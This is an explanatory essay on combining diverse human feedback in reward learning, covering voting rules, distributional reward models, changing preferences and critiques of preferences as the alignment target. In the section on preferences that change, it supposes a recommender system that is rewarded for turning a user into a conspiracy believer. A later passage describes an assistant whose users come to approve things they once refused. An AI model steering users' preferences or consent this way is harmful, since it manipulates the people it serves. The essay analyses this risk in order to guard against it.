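*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the rater is or which criterion they applied. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on pooled comparisons teaches the chatbot to leave the grants out, which slightly helps most users and badly hurts the students who need the money.

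They proved that, with unlimited comparisons of random pairs and a separate score for each response, the fitted scores rank responses by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that a response wins against the others. This follows because, at the best fit, each response's average predicted win rate equals its actual one. The same increasing function turns every score into an average predicted win rate, so a response that wins more often must have a higher score.

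Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A:

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest score, although a majority prefers A to each of the others. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known faults of the Borda count. If the developer had left out C, which nobody ranks first, A would have won. B isn't obviously the wrong choice, though, since nobody ranks it last. Halpern and colleagues point out that the Borda count tends to favour compromises over responses that divide people.

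It also rewards lying. If the 60% claimed to like C more than B, B's average would fall to 40% and C's would rise to 50%, so A would come first.

Pooling ranks responses by their average value if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every response. But Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover that ranking from comparisons alone.

Their own method, distributional preference learning, at least detects the disagreement. The reward model gives each response a range of scores instead of one. In the simpler version, the range is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, and

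P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A large s means that people, or criteria, disagree about the response. More data doesn't remove this spread, unlike the uncertainty from having too few comparisons. Another version assigns a probability to each score on a fixed list.

They tested both on an Anthropic dataset in which raters judged half the pairs of responses by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The model wasn't given the criterion used for each pair. With the simpler version, the responses themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the combined data. This drop showed that the model was missing information that affected the ratings.

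The researchers then showed the reward models pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. One answer in each pair was safe and the other harmful. The last two rows use the version with a fixed list of scores:

| Reward model | Training data | Scored the harmful answer higher | Agreed with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
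| One score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| One score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, using the average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, using the bottom 1% | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last row judges each answer by a score it has a 99% chance of exceeding, so a helpful but harmful answer does badly. The improvement came from this cautious rule, since using a range of scores without it slightly worsened the results. Using the rule is another choice about whose wishes count, because it gives the most weight to whoever likes a response least. The test measured how reward models score answers, so we don't know how a chatbot trained on those scores would behave.

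### Choosing a voting rule on purpose

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that developers should choose the rule for combining preferences deliberately. Social choice theory, which studies such rules, offers many candidates but no perfect one. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that only a dictatorship can meet all of these conditions when there are at least three options:

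- The rule works for any set of individual rankings and always produces a complete, transitive ranking.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Reasonable rules can disagree completely. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters:

| Voters | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
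| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count puts C first. Instant runoff, which removes the option with the fewest first-place votes and counts again, puts A first. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so comparing the options in pairs gives a cycle with no winner. Ranked pairs breaks the cycle by ignoring the narrowest majority, and puts B first.

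Conitzer and colleagues suggest making the choice explicit by asking several raters to rank the same responses, combining their rankings with a chosen rule, and training the reward model on the result. A developer could also train a model to predict how different kinds of people would rate a response, then hold a simulated vote among a representative sample, though someone would still have to decide whom the sample should represent.

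The rule should also handle near-duplicates. In another of their examples, 52% of a group want to eat at a Chinese restaurant and 48% at an Indian one. If the ballot lists the two floors of the Chinese restaurant separately and its supporters split evenly, the Indian restaurant wins with 48%. Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, and the Borda count handles duplicates badly. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, but the developer has to define "close".

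A reward model can rank two responses in the opposite order from every rater, which no ordinary voting rule would do. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that this can happen when the model has a restricted form, such as a linear one. The same few parameters must also fit all the other comparisons, and those can outweigh the unanimous one.

If each person compares A and B once and each option wins half the time, we can't tell whether the raters are all indifferent or split into two equal groups with strong opposing views. If each person compares the pair twice, indifferent people repeat their first answer half the time, while committed people almost always do. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person are enough, under mild conditions, to identify the mix of preferences in a population. A developer could then optimise for any chosen balance between the average person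 and the worst off.

Another option, Nash learning from human feedback, does without a single score. It looks for a policy whose responses people prefer over those of any other policy at least half the time. For the 23 voters, this policy gives B 64% of the time, A 27% and C 9%.

Halpern and colleagues also report how much average value this can lose when everyone's values lie between 0 and 1 and raters are Boltzmann-rational with a large β. In the worst case, the best achievable average is about β/2 times Nash learning's average, and no method that gets one comparison per person can guarantee a smaller ratio. For an ordinary reward model optimised without a drift penalty, the worst-case ratio is at least about β.

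### One designer for everyone

Inverse reward design (IRD) has the same problem, though less visibly. It takes the designer's intended objective as the true one, so if it works perfectly, Alice's robot learns what Alice wants, including what she wants on behalf of other people who use the lawn. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) raises this problem for every method that learns from examples, since someone must first decide whose examples to use. Collecting more data doesn't settle this, because facts about what people choose don't establish what a machine ought to do.

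Adding designers doesn't solve the problem by itself. Suppose Alice's weight on grass is −2.5 and Bob's is −1.5, and each writes a proxy for the original grid. Alice's proxy leads to the dirt detour and Bob's leads across the grass. If the robot multiplies the two likelihoods, as Ratner and colleagues did with proxies from one designer, it treats both proxies as evidence about a single shared weight. The evidence cancels out, and the robot still gives each weight a probability of 50%, treating the designers' disagreement as uncertainty about one weight. It could infer their weights separately, but then it would need a rule for combining them.

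### Preferences that change

Even one person's preferences can change over time. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that a policy trained on comparisons keeps optimising for the preferences recorded in them, even as its users and the world change. The system may also change its users' preferences.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process to cover preferences that change and that the system can influence. It adds the person's cognitive state θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's action a affects both the next state of the world s′ and the person's next cognitive state θ′, with probability P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a). The reward R_θ(s, a, s′) depends on which θ is used to evaluate the transition.

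In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob values this at −100 per step as he is now, but would value it at +100 as a believer. Suppose doing nothing is always worth 0 and there are ten steps:

| Whose judgement counts | Conspiracies at every step | Nothing at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 | 0 |
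| Bob's at the start | 10 × (−100) = −1,000 | 0 |

A recommender system that maximises clicks over time uses something close to the objective in the first row, so it is rewarded for turning Bob into a believer. The objective in the second row protects him here. But if Bob had already been a believer at the start, that objective would favour showing him conspiracies forever, even if he would otherwise have grown out of them.

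We can't work out which row is right from the numbers. If we replace the conspiracy theories with piano lessons that Bob hates at first and later loves, the table stays the same, but many of us would now favour the influence. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing whose judgement counts and found that each either risked unwanted influence or was too cautious to be practical. They are still cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of whose judgement should count.

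### The case against preferences as the target

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are useful evidence of what people value but the wrong target for AI systems.

Preferences can be incomplete. Suppose someone has to choose between a democratic country where they risk poverty and a prosperous one without political freedom. They may not prefer either, yet not be indifferent. An extra $100 in the democratic country probably wouldn't make them prefer it, as it would if they were indifferent. No single score can represent this, because democracy plus $100 has to score higher than democracy alone, so the two can't both score the same as prosperity. A system trained on forced choices would infer a preference that people don't have and might then steer them towards it.

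A common defence of completeness is that people with incomplete preferences can be exploited. This person might swap democracy plus $100 for prosperity, then prosperity for plain democracy, and end up $100 poorer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people can prevent this by never accepting an option that is worse than one they have already turned down.

Defenders of the preference view have a better reply, that people do trade off their values in many tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single score for buying groceries, planning a trip or solving maths homework. Any system that acts must also choose something. Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that even methods that keep several objectives separate must eventually weigh them, pick arbitrarily or ask a person, so giving up the single score doesn't remove the trade-off. For a decision like emigrating, though, asking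 the person is probably right, and a system with one score for everything has no particular reason to ask once it is confident of that score.

Preferences also leave out people's reasons. Spizzirri notes that the same choice could express a deep ethical commitment, a whim, conformity or a misunderstanding. The reason matters in new situations. If Alice picks a quiet route because a baby is asleep in the car, she may want a faster one when the baby is awake.

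Defenders of preferences as the target can answer that it should be informed preferences, meaning what people would choose if they knew the facts and had thought it through. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution. It deals with misunderstandings but not with changes in a person's values, because the old and new preferences may be equally well informed. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) adds that preferences can be harmful or may have adapted to poor circumstances. The preference view can deal with harmful preferences by also counting those of the victims, but that again requires a way to compare different people's preferences.

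The third objection is that raters apply the standards of a role instead of reporting what they personally want. When contractors judged whether InstructGPT's responses followed instructions, they were judging whether each one was a good response of its kind. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that RLHF already trains models to meet the standards of a role, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards openly. For example, most users might enjoy a model that reproduces copyrighted stories, but a negotiated standard could give copyright holders a veto. Gabriel similarly wants principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, and notes that rights are hard to aggregate. If benefits and harms are added together, enough small benefits to other people can outweigh any violation of a right.

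The strongest reply here is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that everyone's preferences, and the AI system's, meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, that people agree on the probabilities, and that the system prefers whatever everyone prefers. Its utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

A system that meets the conditions but follows some other standard will sometimes fail to favour an option that everyone prefers. A defender can still support the copyright veto as a policy people would prefer once they understood its effects. However, the theorem doesn't set the weights, and it assumes complete preferences, so anyone who rejects that assumption can reject the conclusion. Negotiation also leaves the choice of norms unsettled when people can't agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using the norms people would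 hypothetically agree on, but someone has to work out what those are.

Spizzirri's own argument applies to any fixed target, including a written constitution, because a capable system changes the world its target was written for. Suppose an assistant learns to obtain users' consent, and they come to trust it so much that they approve things they would once have refused. Their approval still counts as consent as originally defined, but it may no longer be the kind of consent that mattered.

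Spizzirri objects to targets that stop updating, and a natural reply is to keep asking people what they want. An assistance game keeps updating, but only among the objectives its designers included. If none of those objectives distinguishes free consent from manipulated consent, the machine can't learn the difference, just as a robot without a feature for lava can't learn to avoid it.

### Learning several values separately

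Some researchers try to keep more of this structure in what the machine learns. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give each value its own reward function and give each person a set of weights:

reward for person i = Σₖ wᵢₖ × Rₖ

Rₖ measures how well an action serves value k, and wᵢₖ is how much person i cares about that value. Suppose two drivers agree on which routes are fast and which are safe, but one cares mostly about speed and the other about safety. A pooled reward would represent them as one driver who cares moderately about both. Modeling the values separately captures both their agreement about the routes, in Rₖ, and their different priorities, in wᵢₖ.

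The researchers combine preference-based learning with inverse reinforcement learning, and test the method on a simulated firefighting task and on route choice in a road network modelled on Shanghai's. On the road network, correlated values make it hard to learn how much weight a person gives each one. If the fastest route is also the safest, for example, a driver who cares about speed and a driver who cares about safety will both take it, so their choices don't reveal which value matters to them.

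Someone also has to list the relevant values in advance, and a weighted sum limits how they can combine. Suppose one route scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, a second scores 0 for speed and 10 for safety, and a third scores 4 for both. No weights make the third route the best, so the method can't represent a driver who insists on some speed and some safety.

A group of reward models can represent disagreement without a list of values. Halpern and colleagues describe a method that fits a small set of models that together reproduce the population's win rates. For the 60–40 split over A and B, one model with a weight of 60% would score A higher, and another with a weight of 40% would score B higher. The system could then show both responses or give each user the one that suits them, though matching users' tastes may reinforce their existing views. Neither option is possible when people have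 to share one outcome, such as the route of a car with both drivers in it.
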